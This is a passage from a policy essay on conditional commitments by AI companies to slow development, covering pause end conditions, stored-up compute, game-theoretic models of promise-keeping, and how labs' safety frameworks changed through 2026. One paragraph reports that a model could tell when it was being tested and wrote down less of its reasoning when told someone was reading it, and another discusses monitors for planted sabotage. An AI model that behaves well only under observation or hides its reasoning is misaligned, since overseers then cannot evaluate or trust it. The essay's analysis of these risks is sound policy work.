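| Fixed period | The date arrives before anyone has made AI safer | The parties keep renewing it |
| Safety milestone | The company passes a test that misses the danger | Nobody knows how to reach the milestone |
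| Outside clearance | The assessors give in to pressure | The assessors fear blame for approving more than for delaying |
| New agreement | The parties drop the duty once it becomes expensive | One party benefits from the delay and rejects every offer |

A fixed period is the easiest end condition to write down. The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked for "at least 6 months" (cited in *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*), and MacAskill's proposal sets a month for calling a convention. A date lets companies and investors plan, but the pause then ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. Waiting can also be risky, because the company's current AI model keeps running. In the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), if computing power stays constant, a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds to this risk. If Northmoor's current AI model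 carried a 0.5% risk each month, a six-month pause would add about three percentage points, which the safety work would have to offset.

A safety milestone ties the end of the slowdown to its purpose, but the details of the test matter a great deal. Northmoor's monitoring has to catch 95% of planted sabotage in two consecutive tests. Suppose each test contains 100 independent acts of sabotage. A monitor that catches 95% in the long run passes a single test 62% of the time and two in a row only 38% of the time. A monitor that catches 93% passes a single test 29% of the time, so with monthly tests and unlimited attempts it would take about 15 months on average to pass two in a row. Larger tests would distinguish the two monitors better, and limiting the number of attempts would stop a company from passing by repeating the test until it gets lucky.

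Models that recognise a test are a more serious problem. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A company could honestly meet a milestone with a model that behaves well only under observation. Pachocki's milestone, better understanding and monitoring of AI behaviour, targets this problem but has no pass mark yet. If the science doesn't advance, a company bound by such a milestone could have to wait indefinitely.

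Outside clearance lets assessors weigh evidence that a written test leaves out. Whether the pause continues by default matters most when that evidence is inconclusive. In summer 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. 80,000 Hours reports that the testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A clearance requirement would have kept the pause going, while a right to object might not have. Requiring clearance is safer, but assessors then need deadlines and a duty to publish their reasons so that they can't put off an uncomfortable decision.

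Requiring all signatories to reach a new agreement before the pause ends works if they dislike the pause about equally. But a company that was behind when the pause began might prefer to keep the leader waiting, and could demand concessions for its consent. Allowing a majority to end the pause removes that company's veto but makes it easier for the signatories to abandon their duty to pause together.

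Combining the conditions helps. Northmoor could promise to stop for at least three months, and then until an outside panel agreed that it had reached the milestone. The panel would have to reconsider every three months, and the duty to stop would end after two years unless the panel voted to extend it. This time limit would give Northmoor a reason to wait for it to expire instead of investing in safety, but without a limit, few companies would sign a promise whose milestone might be unreachable.

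### Rushing before the trigger

A company that expects to stop development has a reason to bring training runs forward, buy chips early and generate training data to use later. The AI Futures Project names this stockpiling of data as one of the main weaknesses of a complete stop.

The effect could be large compared with what the duty then allows. Suppose Northmoor sees the trigger coming three months ahead and raises its capabilities share from 65% to 90%. The extra 25 percentage points over three months equal the computing power that a 5% allowance would provide in 15 months. The rush would also bring the trigger closer, leaving Northmoor less time to study its models just as they became more dangerous.

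Each duty encourages a different kind of rush. The nine-month rule rewards a company for finishing models sooner, because the waiting period starts when training ends. A perplexity limit gives a company a reason to get its best model in place before the limit applies. A risk ceiling that is already in force encourages rushing the least, because the assessors would count the rush as a risk.

Phasing in the duty gives companies less to gain by rushing. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pilot a 5–20% safety share immediately, mainly to work out the rules, but this would also limit how much they could divert at the last moment. An agreement could also average each company's compute shares over the previous year, so that Northmoor's three-month surge would reduce its allowance afterwards. Frequent tests would also help by shortening the time between the first sign of the trigger and the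 ruling. But a company can see its own results before any auditor does, so some rushing is probably unavoidable.

### Stored-up compute

If a company keeps buying chips while it is forbidden to use them for research, it can progress faster when the duty ends than it could have before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a long US–China deal that would hold back software progress while computing power kept growing. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If computing power has grown by a factor of k, the explosion is therefore faster by a factor of

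5^(log₁₀ k)

In Plan A, computing power grows about fivefold a year at first. The table applies that rate to pauses of six months and one year, and gives Forethought's rounded figures for longer pauses.

| Length of pause | Growth in compute | Speed-up afterwards | A 12-month explosion would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 1.8 times | 7 months |
| 1 year | 5 times | 3 times | 4 months |
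| About 3 years | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| About 10 years | 10,000 times | 600 times | Less than a day |

With a one-year pause, the explosion would end about 16 months from now instead of 12, but the most dangerous period would last only four months instead of twelve. The period would actually shrink by less than this, since computing power would also grow during an explosion without a pause. Even so, the pause is a poor trade unless people use the year to make AI much safer.

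Whether a faster restart is more dangerous depends on how risk grows with speed. If doubling the speed doubles the risk per month, the risk lasts half as long, so the total stays the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes this and finds that an early pause can reduce risk even though compute keeps growing, but that a pause starting after month 12.8 raises it. If risk grows faster than speed, for instance because people can't monitor development fast enough, catching up quickly could make even an early pause harmful. Forethought adds that stored-up compute matters less to someone who already considers catastrophe almost certain, and much more to someone who thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion.

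Stored-up compute also makes the pause less stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that needs 12 months to catch up when a mutual pause begins, but only 5.7 months after both sides have complied for two years. Unused algorithms add to the temptation to break the agreement, as they would under a perplexity limit.

Compute floors reduce idle capacity but don't remove the danger, because Northmoor could move its 70,000 customer chips back to research. That would lose it revenue and break contracts, but this deters Northmoor only while research is worth less to it than those sales.

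Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first, by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Governments could lift such a ban if it proved a mistake, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. But Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer. It concedes that progress through larger computers is probably safer in one respect, because it allows big models that reason in readable text. Software improvements are also easier for secret projects to steal.

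A single company can't control the world's chip factories, but it can agree to restart gradually. After its formal release, Northmoor could let its capabilities share double every three months, from 5% to 10%, then 20% and 40%, and would return to its old share of 65% after about 11 months. Auditors would have to stay until then, and the duty would not end in practice until that point.

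## Whether a promise made early survives later racing pressure

A promise to slow down requires little of a company until the trigger comes, and then it requires a great deal. By then the company may be months ahead of its rivals, with an automated research workforce that it has promised not to use. Economists and game theorists have studied promises like this since the 1950s, and their models help show which ones a company would still keep under that pressure.

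### The case for promising early

A promise to slow down later is easier to sign than a promise to slow down now, because the slowdown might begin in three years or never, and some of the managers who sign will have left by then.

An early promise is also easier to agree on because nobody yet knows who will be ahead. Suppose two companies expect a race to be worth $900 billion to the winner and $100 billion to the loser, while a joint slowdown would be worth $600 billion to each. A company that gives itself an even chance of winning values the race at $500 billion, so it prefers the slowdown. Once it puts its chance above 62.5%, it prefers to race. Both companies can sign an early promise while they are still unsure, but they have to judge their chances realistically. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, at least one is wrong, but neither will sign.

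A formal model of an AI race supports the same conclusion. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each of n teams a random capability c between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, and the AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's enmity e towards its rivals ranges from 0, if it doesn't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

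Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / μ = 1/n

so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

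| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams don't know where they stand, which is a reason to reach an agreement before they find out. This evidence is indirect because the teams in the model make no promises. The model also suggests that testing could add risk, since a commitment needs regular measurements and publishing them shows companies who is leading. But if each company already knows its own capability, publication does no harm in the first and third rows and lowers the risk in the second.

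The third advantage of an early promise is that other people can plan around it, provided they believe Northmoor will keep it. If Southgate, an invented rival, expects Northmoor to stop at the trigger, it has less need to cut corners to keep up. A government can train auditors in time, and customers can prepare for a year without new models.

### Why the best plan changes

Those benefits come before the slowdown, which gives Northmoor a reason to take them and then keep training. Suppose signing brings it benefits worth 5, because Southgate invests more in safety and the government drops a stricter bill, and it would lose 3 by stopping at the trigger. Signing and then stopping would leave it 2 better off. But when the trigger comes, Northmoor already has the 5, and it can either stop and lose 3 or keep training and lose nothing. If Southgate and the government expect this, they won't provide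 the benefits.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described it for governments. They call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in each period, given past decisions and given that the policymaker will choose later policies in the same way. In their two-period version, a government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and people respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, which depend on the policies through the functions X₁ and X₂. Social welfare is S. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so the government chooses π₂ to satisfy

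(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could bind itself at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

This term represents how expecting the later policy changes what people do beforehand. A government that waits to decide leaves this term out, and gets a worse result unless the term is zero.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build flood defences there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build, and the government pays for the defences. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would invent less.

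Kydland and Prescott stress that the temptation to break a promise does not come from short-sightedness. Their policymaker considers the whole future at every step and never changes its goals. More far-sighted managers at Northmoor would therefore face the same temptation, and a new chief executive with different goals would have a separate reason to break the promise.

Companies can also have good reasons to change a plan. Before the trigger comes, Northmoor might learn that automated research is much safer than it had feared. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules allows for this, because a rule can depend on later events if the policymaker commits in advance to how it will respond to them. Northmoor could state in its promise what evidence would cancel the slowdown and let the determination body judge that evidence. Keeping a general right to revise the promise is much riskier, since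 such a right allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

An AI company is comparable to a government only to the extent that other people act on the promise. If nobody does, Northmoor gains no early benefits from promising, and the only problem left is the ordinary temptation to race.

### How a promisor can bind itself

The usual remedy is to change one's own incentives in advance. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $16,500, the house would now cost him $21,500, more than it is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up some of his freedom.

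Northmoor's $2 billion deposit, like the bet in Schelling's example, makes a later choice more expensive, and it can fail in the same way. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Suppose a foundation would receive Northmoor's deposit after a breach. If the deposit is large enough to make Northmoor keep its promise, the foundation expects to receive nothing, so it might accept $100 million to waive its claim. Northmoor could then race for $100 million instead of $2 billion. Schelling's solution is to make the bet with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much.

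A company can also stake its reputation on a promise, but this works only if outsiders can see the promise and check whether the company kept it. A training run inside a company's own data centre is easy to hide, so checking requires evaluators with inside access. The company must also expect to need its reputation later. In Schelling's examples, a union or an insurer holds to its position because it has other negotiations to come. A company that expects to win a decisive lead may not care much about its next agreement.

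Vague wording also lets whoever made a promise escape it by reinterpreting it and claiming to have kept it. Schelling points out that the other side may even help make the excuse if it prefers the new outcome. Two companies that both want to resume training could easily agree that "substantial" automation hasn't happened yet.

An exact number doesn't fully protect a promise from later pressure. Schelling doubts that a union could commit itself firmly to a wage of $2.07½, since nobody could say why it shouldn't accept $2.02¼. The union has more to defend if the number comes from a principle, such as profit sharing. A perplexity limit of 0.69 has the same weakness if the companies can't explain why 0.68 would be too low. They could write the reason for the limit beside the number, so that anyone proposing to change the number has to address the reason too.

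Much of Schelling's essay is about commitments people make to win a bargain, including threats. A threat that works never has to be carried out. A promise to slow down is harder to sustain because, once its trigger is met, it works only if whoever made it slows down and accepts the full disadvantage of doing so.

### A game between two companies

A small game shows how large a penalty would have to be. The payoffs are invented numbers for how good each outcome is for a company, taking into account the danger to the company itself. Northmoor's payoff is listed first.

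| | Southgate keeps its promise | Southgate breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Northmoor keeps its promise** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Northmoor breaks it** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If Southgate keeps its promise, Northmoor gets 8 by breaking its own and 6 by keeping it. If Southgate breaks its promise, Northmoor gets 4 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. Northmoor does better by breaking its promise in both cases, and Southgate faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both break their promises and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both kept them.

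Suppose a company loses P whenever it breaks the promise. If its rival keeps the promise, breaking it is worth 8 − P, so keeping it is better if P is above 2. If its rival breaks the promise, breaking it is worth 4 − P, so keeping it is better only if P is above 3.

With a penalty between 2 and 3, each company wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. If Northmoor thinks there is a probability q that Southgate will keep its promise, keeping is worth 6q + (1 − q) and breaking is worth 8q + 4(1 − q) − P. Keeping is therefore better if

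q > 3 − P

A slightly larger penalty can greatly reduce how much Northmoor has to trust Southgate. Northmoor has to be more than 90% sure that Southgate will keep its promise when the penalty is 2.1, but 10% is enough when the penalty is 2.9.

Companies respond to the expected penalty, so if half of all breaches go unpunished, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect. The last column below applies to a leader that would get 11, instead of 8, by breaking the promise alone.

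| Chance that a breach leads to punishment | Keeping is best if the rival keeps | Keeping is best whatever the rival does | Keeping is best for the leader if the rival keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 5 |
| 50% | Above 4 | Above 6 | Above 10 |
| 10% | Above 20 | Above 30 | Above 50 |

A penalty that is large enough at signing can become too small later. Suppose the companies are level when they sign, and they choose a penalty of 4 that every breach is certain to incur. Both would keep the promise. Then Northmoor pulls ahead, and racing alone becomes worth 11 to it. Even after the penalty, it gets 7 by racing, which is more than the 6 it gets by keeping its promise. Southgate, now behind, gets 1 by keeping its promise and nothing by breaking it (4 − 4), so it stays slowed while Northmoor races.

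Companies can make an early promise more likely to survive racing pressure if the penalty for breaking it grows with the prize for winning the race, for instance by setting the penalty as a share of the company's value instead of a fixed sum. They also need a court or another body that can collect it. Because better detection of violations reduces the penalty needed to deter them, spending on evaluators can help as much as a bigger deposit.

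The game also depends on the companies believing that a race would be worse for them than a joint slowdown. If each expected a payoff of 7 from a race instead of 4, they would prefer it to a joint slowdown worth 6 and have no reason to sign. The payoffs leave out harm to everyone else, so the companies might prefer to race when the public would want them to stop.

### Making one promise depend on another

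A reciprocal clause makes each company's duty depend on what the others do, so Southgate could avoid being the only company that slows down. But the wording matters. If two companies each promise to match the other, they keep their promises whether both slow down or both race. Other pairs of promises contradict each other. For example, if two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, no prices can satisfy both advertisements.

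*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids these puzzles by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its action. In one of the paper's examples, two people getting divorced each choose a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. A flexible lawyer is at least as good for each spouse as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does. If both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, even though the couple's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

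Northmoor and Southgate could do something similar by signing a text under which each company slows down at the trigger if the other has signed the same text, and races otherwise. If both sign, each gets 6. If Southgate refuses, both race and it gets 4. Southgate is therefore better off signing, even without a penalty, as long as the terms take effect automatically.

Kalai and colleagues prove a much more general result for two-player games with a finite number of options. With a rich enough set of commitments, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least the minimum the other could hold it to. In Northmoor's game, those outcomes include both the joint slowdown and the race, so the companies still have to settle on the right agreement. Kalai and colleagues note that two parties choosing from many possible contracts are unlikely to pick the same one without talking first.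 The technique also works for more than two players if those punishing a defector can coordinate.

In these models, every commitment is carried out exactly as written. The flexible lawyer never changes sides, and each spouse's lawyer knows which type the other is. Northmoor, by contrast, could sign the text and then race in secret. Kalai and colleagues leave commitments that others can't fully observe as an open question, and the earlier papers they cite reach different conclusions about whether such commitments can change the outcome.

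A reciprocal clause can still deter secret racing if the other company finds out quickly. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the slowdown, and Southgate starts racing as soon as it discovers Northmoor's breach. If it discovers the breach after a fraction f of the period, Northmoor gets

8f + 4(1 − f) = 4 + 4f

This total is less than 6 if f is below one half. For a leader that gets 11 while it races alone, the total is 4 + 7f, so Southgate has to discover the breach within the first 29% of the period. In a 12-month slowdown, the deadlines are six months for an equal and about three and a half months for a leader. METR's study of Anthropic's progress took 85 days with the company's help, so this kind of detection is possible but leaves little room for delay. The deadlines would be shorter if progress early in the slowdown were worth more than progress later.

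### One defection, or a false report of one

The clause that keeps Southgate from starting to race too late can also end the whole agreement. The AI Futures Project suggests that if every company trusted the risk assessments, the race could become a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which companies slow down step by step as they see others do the same. But it calls this very fragile, because if one company defects, they could all go back to racing.

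An agreement is more likely to collapse when more companies sign it. Suppose each company independently has a 10% chance of breaking its promise in a given year, and a single breach releases everyone. The chance of collapse that year is then 19% with two companies, 41% with five, and 65% with ten. If a five-company agreement collapsed only at the second breach, the chance would fall to 8%. After a first breach, the other four companies would have to tolerate one company racing, at least for a while, which would be easier if it was far behind.

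A false report can do as much damage as a real breach. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies are cheating, and a monitoring system flags 90% of the cheats but also 5% of the honest companies. It would flag 45 cheats and about 48 honest companies, so slightly more than half of the alarms would be false. If an alarm is enough to release the other companies from their commitments, they may start racing over a breach that never happened. The accused company will then see them racing and conclude that they have broken the agreement.

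False reports of a breach could also be deliberate. A leading company that wants to get out of its promise could falsely accuse a rival and resume training at once, so an accusation alone shouldn't release the company that makes it. The body that rules on whether the trigger has been met could also rule on breaches, under a similar deadline.

The default during the dispute is harder to choose here than for the trigger. A company that really is cheating gains ground if everyone must stay slowed until the ruling, but if everyone may race, any company can escape its commitment by accusing another. One compromise would let the other companies match a proven breach and go no further. If the panel found that Northmoor had trained one model above the limit, Southgate could train one of similar ability, and then both would be bound again. A quick preliminary ruling would also help, since the clause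 loses its force if a breach goes unanswered for too long.

Companies may also refuse to show their records because they fear rivals will use them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players with private information, who can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on each other's commitments. The players cooperate and reveal what they know, but if one deviates, the others punish the deviator and withhold their information from it. Northmoor could open its records only to evaluators who also had access to Southgate's. But withholding records can only punish later cheating, because Northmoor can't take back what it has already disclosed.

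### Promise now, slow now or decide later

The theory doesn't settle whether an early promise is the best choice, because the alternatives can fail too.

| Approach | What it costs now | What has to go right later |
|---|---|---|
| Promise now, slow down at the trigger | Tests, outside access and any deposit | Someone spots the trigger in time and the companies keep their word |
| Slow down now | Delayed research and products | The slowdown lasts until the dangerous period |
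| Prepare now, decide later | Reporting rules, auditors and work on verification | A government recognises the danger and acts quickly |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues against waiting because AI researchers have no reliable way to tell when a system will develop dangerous abilities. It therefore calls for conservative limits and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades.

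Some advocates of a halt think a slowdown triggered by automated AI research would start too late. They want the halt to come before anyone trains AI that can automate this research. Once such a system exists, a government has to control how people run it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive inspections. The system could also find more efficient algorithms, which would make limits on hardware less effective.

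Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce. The MIRI proposal would require monitoring for any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, that limit would have to fall to less than one chip within three years. Some advances also arrive all at once, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years of ordinary progress.

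A supporter of conditional promises can accept much of the MIRI argument and respond by setting the trigger lower. If abilities improve gradually, frequent tests and a wide safety margin should catch the danger in time. If they arrive abruptly, as OpenAI's results on open mathematics problems did, nobody knows how wide the margin has to be. The argument is therefore strongest for someone who expects sudden jumps, since even today's models might then be too close to dangerous.

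The AI Futures Project worries that a government planning to act at the Automated Coder milestone might change its mind first, or might take so long to agree that AI had reached the milestone that companies would already have passed more dangerous ones. The group's members have median forecasts for the milestone ranging from 2027 to 2030. With a hypothetical 80% chance each year of keeping its plan, a government would have only a 41% chance of still holding to it after four years. An early slowdown would also set a precedent and give officials experience they could use to run a later one.

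But the project also gives reasons against slowing down early. An early slowdown mostly adds time before AI research is automated and adds less time afterward, so its value depends on when the danger is greatest. It could also use up some of the US lead over China. Still, even the project members least keen on slowing aggressively today think doing so would be neutral or slightly good.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress disagree with both groups. They would prepare now but leave open whether to slow down, because a later decision would be better informed. They cite a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but also Epoch AI's index, which in August 2026 showed no recent acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic, published in November, shows how much the evidence can change in three months. That supports waiting for better data, but it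 also suggests that a government might have little time to use it.

A later slowdown might also be easier to accept. Fist and Khan expect the public and political leaders to demand action if progress speeds up enough to create serious risks. But they warn that this pressure could lead to badly designed or draconian laws, citing the proposed ban on AI data centres. So they want the government to prepare before a crisis by developing careful thresholds, ways to check compliance and the ability to understand automated research.

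A government power to force every American developer to slow down at once is close to a conditional commitment, but it doesn't oblige the government to act. With that power, the government doesn't need promises from the companies and can wait for more evidence. But if it hesitates, the companies are back in the prisoner's dilemma, with no agreement and no penalty for racing. Time inconsistency also applies to the government. Companies that expect it to give in will buy chips and plan for a race, and those investments will make a later slowdown more expensive.

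Sceptics object that any slowdown has downsides. Even Fist and Khan, who take the risks seriously, call slowing frontier AI a "drastic step" because the technology could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would give up beneficial uses of AI and hurt industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They also admit that governments could misuse the monitoring for authoritarian ends, although they think an unrestricted race carries a greater authoritarian risk.

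How much these drawbacks matter depends on how much danger a slowdown would remove. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a year's delay in AI's benefits, a one-year slowdown is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks a full-speed race would probably end in disaster will easily believe that it would, but a sceptic who puts the whole risk at half a percentage point will reject even a slowdown that removes all of it.

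Fist and Khan think a well-designed slowdown could cause smaller losses than this suggests. Companies could move staff and computing power from automated AI research to applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or to defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Innovation as a whole might not slow down then. Companies presumably expect to earn more from their current research, so they would still lose something, but the public might lose much less than the companies would.

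For a sceptic, a conditional promise is less burdensome than an immediate slowdown only if its trigger tracks the danger. AI research can be automated without speeding up, so a sceptic might insist on evidence of both automation and acceleration, which would delay the slowdown if the danger is real.

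## What companies have promised and what they did

Game theory predicts that a company will keep a promise to slow down only if it would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain by racing. AI companies have made such promises since 2018, almost all with no penalty for breaking them, and in 2026 the time came to keep a few of them.

### OpenAI's offer to stop competing

OpenAI made the oldest promise in its *Charter* (2018), out of concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

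The Charter has a promisor, a trigger and a duty, but none of the other parts of a complete commitment. OpenAI itself would judge the rival's chances and decide whether the rival was value-aligned. The clause also applies only if a rival is clearly ahead. Suppose OpenAI and a competitor each believe they have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Each can tell itself that it will get there first, so OpenAI never has to stop, even though this is the kind of race it was worried about. OpenAI has never invoked the clause.

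### The pause pledge that Anthropic made and withdrew

Anthropic made a more specific promise in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both if it became able to build more capable models before it could put the required safeguards in place. The company argued that this would reward safety work, because finishing the safeguards would allow it to move on to the next model.

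This was an if-then commitment like Karnofsky's, but Anthropic could get out of it in two ways. It could loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. Its board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors.

Anthropic amended its policy several times. The October 2024 version added that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that needed its third level of protection, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with unusual access or skill who might steal a model.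 Anthropic never announced a pause under the pledge.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to stop when safeguards fall behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safeguards it plans to build, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models.

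Anthropic's main reason for the change was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR told the magazine that the change was more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't, danger could rise gradually without triggering a warning.

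Anthropic's argument is a good one against a promise that binds only one company in a close race. It is a weaker reason for dropping the pledge, because Anthropic could instead have added a clause that kept the duty to pause if its rivals paused too. In its defence, Anthropic changed the policy openly, and a promise that a company no longer intends to keep is worse than none, because other people may plan around it.

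The new condition puts the duty on the company that finds it hardest to keep, since the leader gains most from racing alone. A lead also buys only a limited delay. If a company is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its rival's pace, its lead lasts

L / (1 − s)

months. With a six-month lead, it can stop for six months or run at half speed for a year. A company with a one-month lead can do very little, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is.

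Anthropic has since revised the policy again, reaching version 3.4 in July. In mid-August, the company said a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Seoul and the duties to halt

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

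This promise to halt has had more signatories than any other, but each signatory chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had crossed them. Two signatories could therefore reach the same level of danger and be committed to different responses. The commitments were voluntary, and nobody could enforce them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. All three also said they intended to explore outside or board oversight, but this did not commit them to accepting it.

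OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, scored a model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. The company would deploy only models scored medium or below and continue developing only those scored high or below. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to release models with High capabilities once it has sufficient safeguards. For Critical capabilities, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

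Read literally, that duty ends as soon as OpenAI has written the standard, which it could do before any model reached the trigger.

The 2025 version also said what OpenAI might do if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It might then lower its own requirements, but only if it:

- confirmed that the risk landscape had really changed
- acknowledged the adjustment publicly
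- judged that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

Rodriguez (2026) of 80,000 Hours sums this up as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well". She complains more broadly that each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models, and can change those limits whenever it likes.

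If every developer followed the conditions, no two could undercut each other indefinitely, because a company can't lower its standards in response to a rival that is already more careful. But one careless developer could lead all the others to lower their standards to just above its own. The test of overall risk would do little to prevent this, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little to the total. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its three main posts on slowing down and releasing Astra in August and September 2026.

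Google DeepMind's commitment was more flexible. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, the company said it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if a model reached an early-warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it added that some safeguards would have much less value if only one company adopted them, and it described these as recommendations to the whole industry.

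### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses how much these documents commit companies to. The researchers, all then at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. The researchers gave supporting quotations and their reasoning for each score.

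Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On the promise to halt development, four companies scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as serious as pausing, and they don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

Several other findings are relevant to whether a company would stop in practice. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, so an outsider often couldn't tell when a company had gone too far. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, as OpenAI's 2025 clause does, and the paper warns that this could let standards fall across the industry. Companies had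 also weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

Some of this is to be expected in a young field, since Stelling and colleagues compare AI companies with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. They also score the text of a framework without checking what the company does, so a company with a low score may keep its promises better than one with a high score. But a framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could promise much more than they do without inventing anything new.

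### The pauses of 2026

None of the steps companies took in summer and autumn 2026, described below, followed from a trigger on automated AI research.

| Step | What set it off | How long it lasted | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The break-in at Hugging Face in July | Varied by workload | Discretion |
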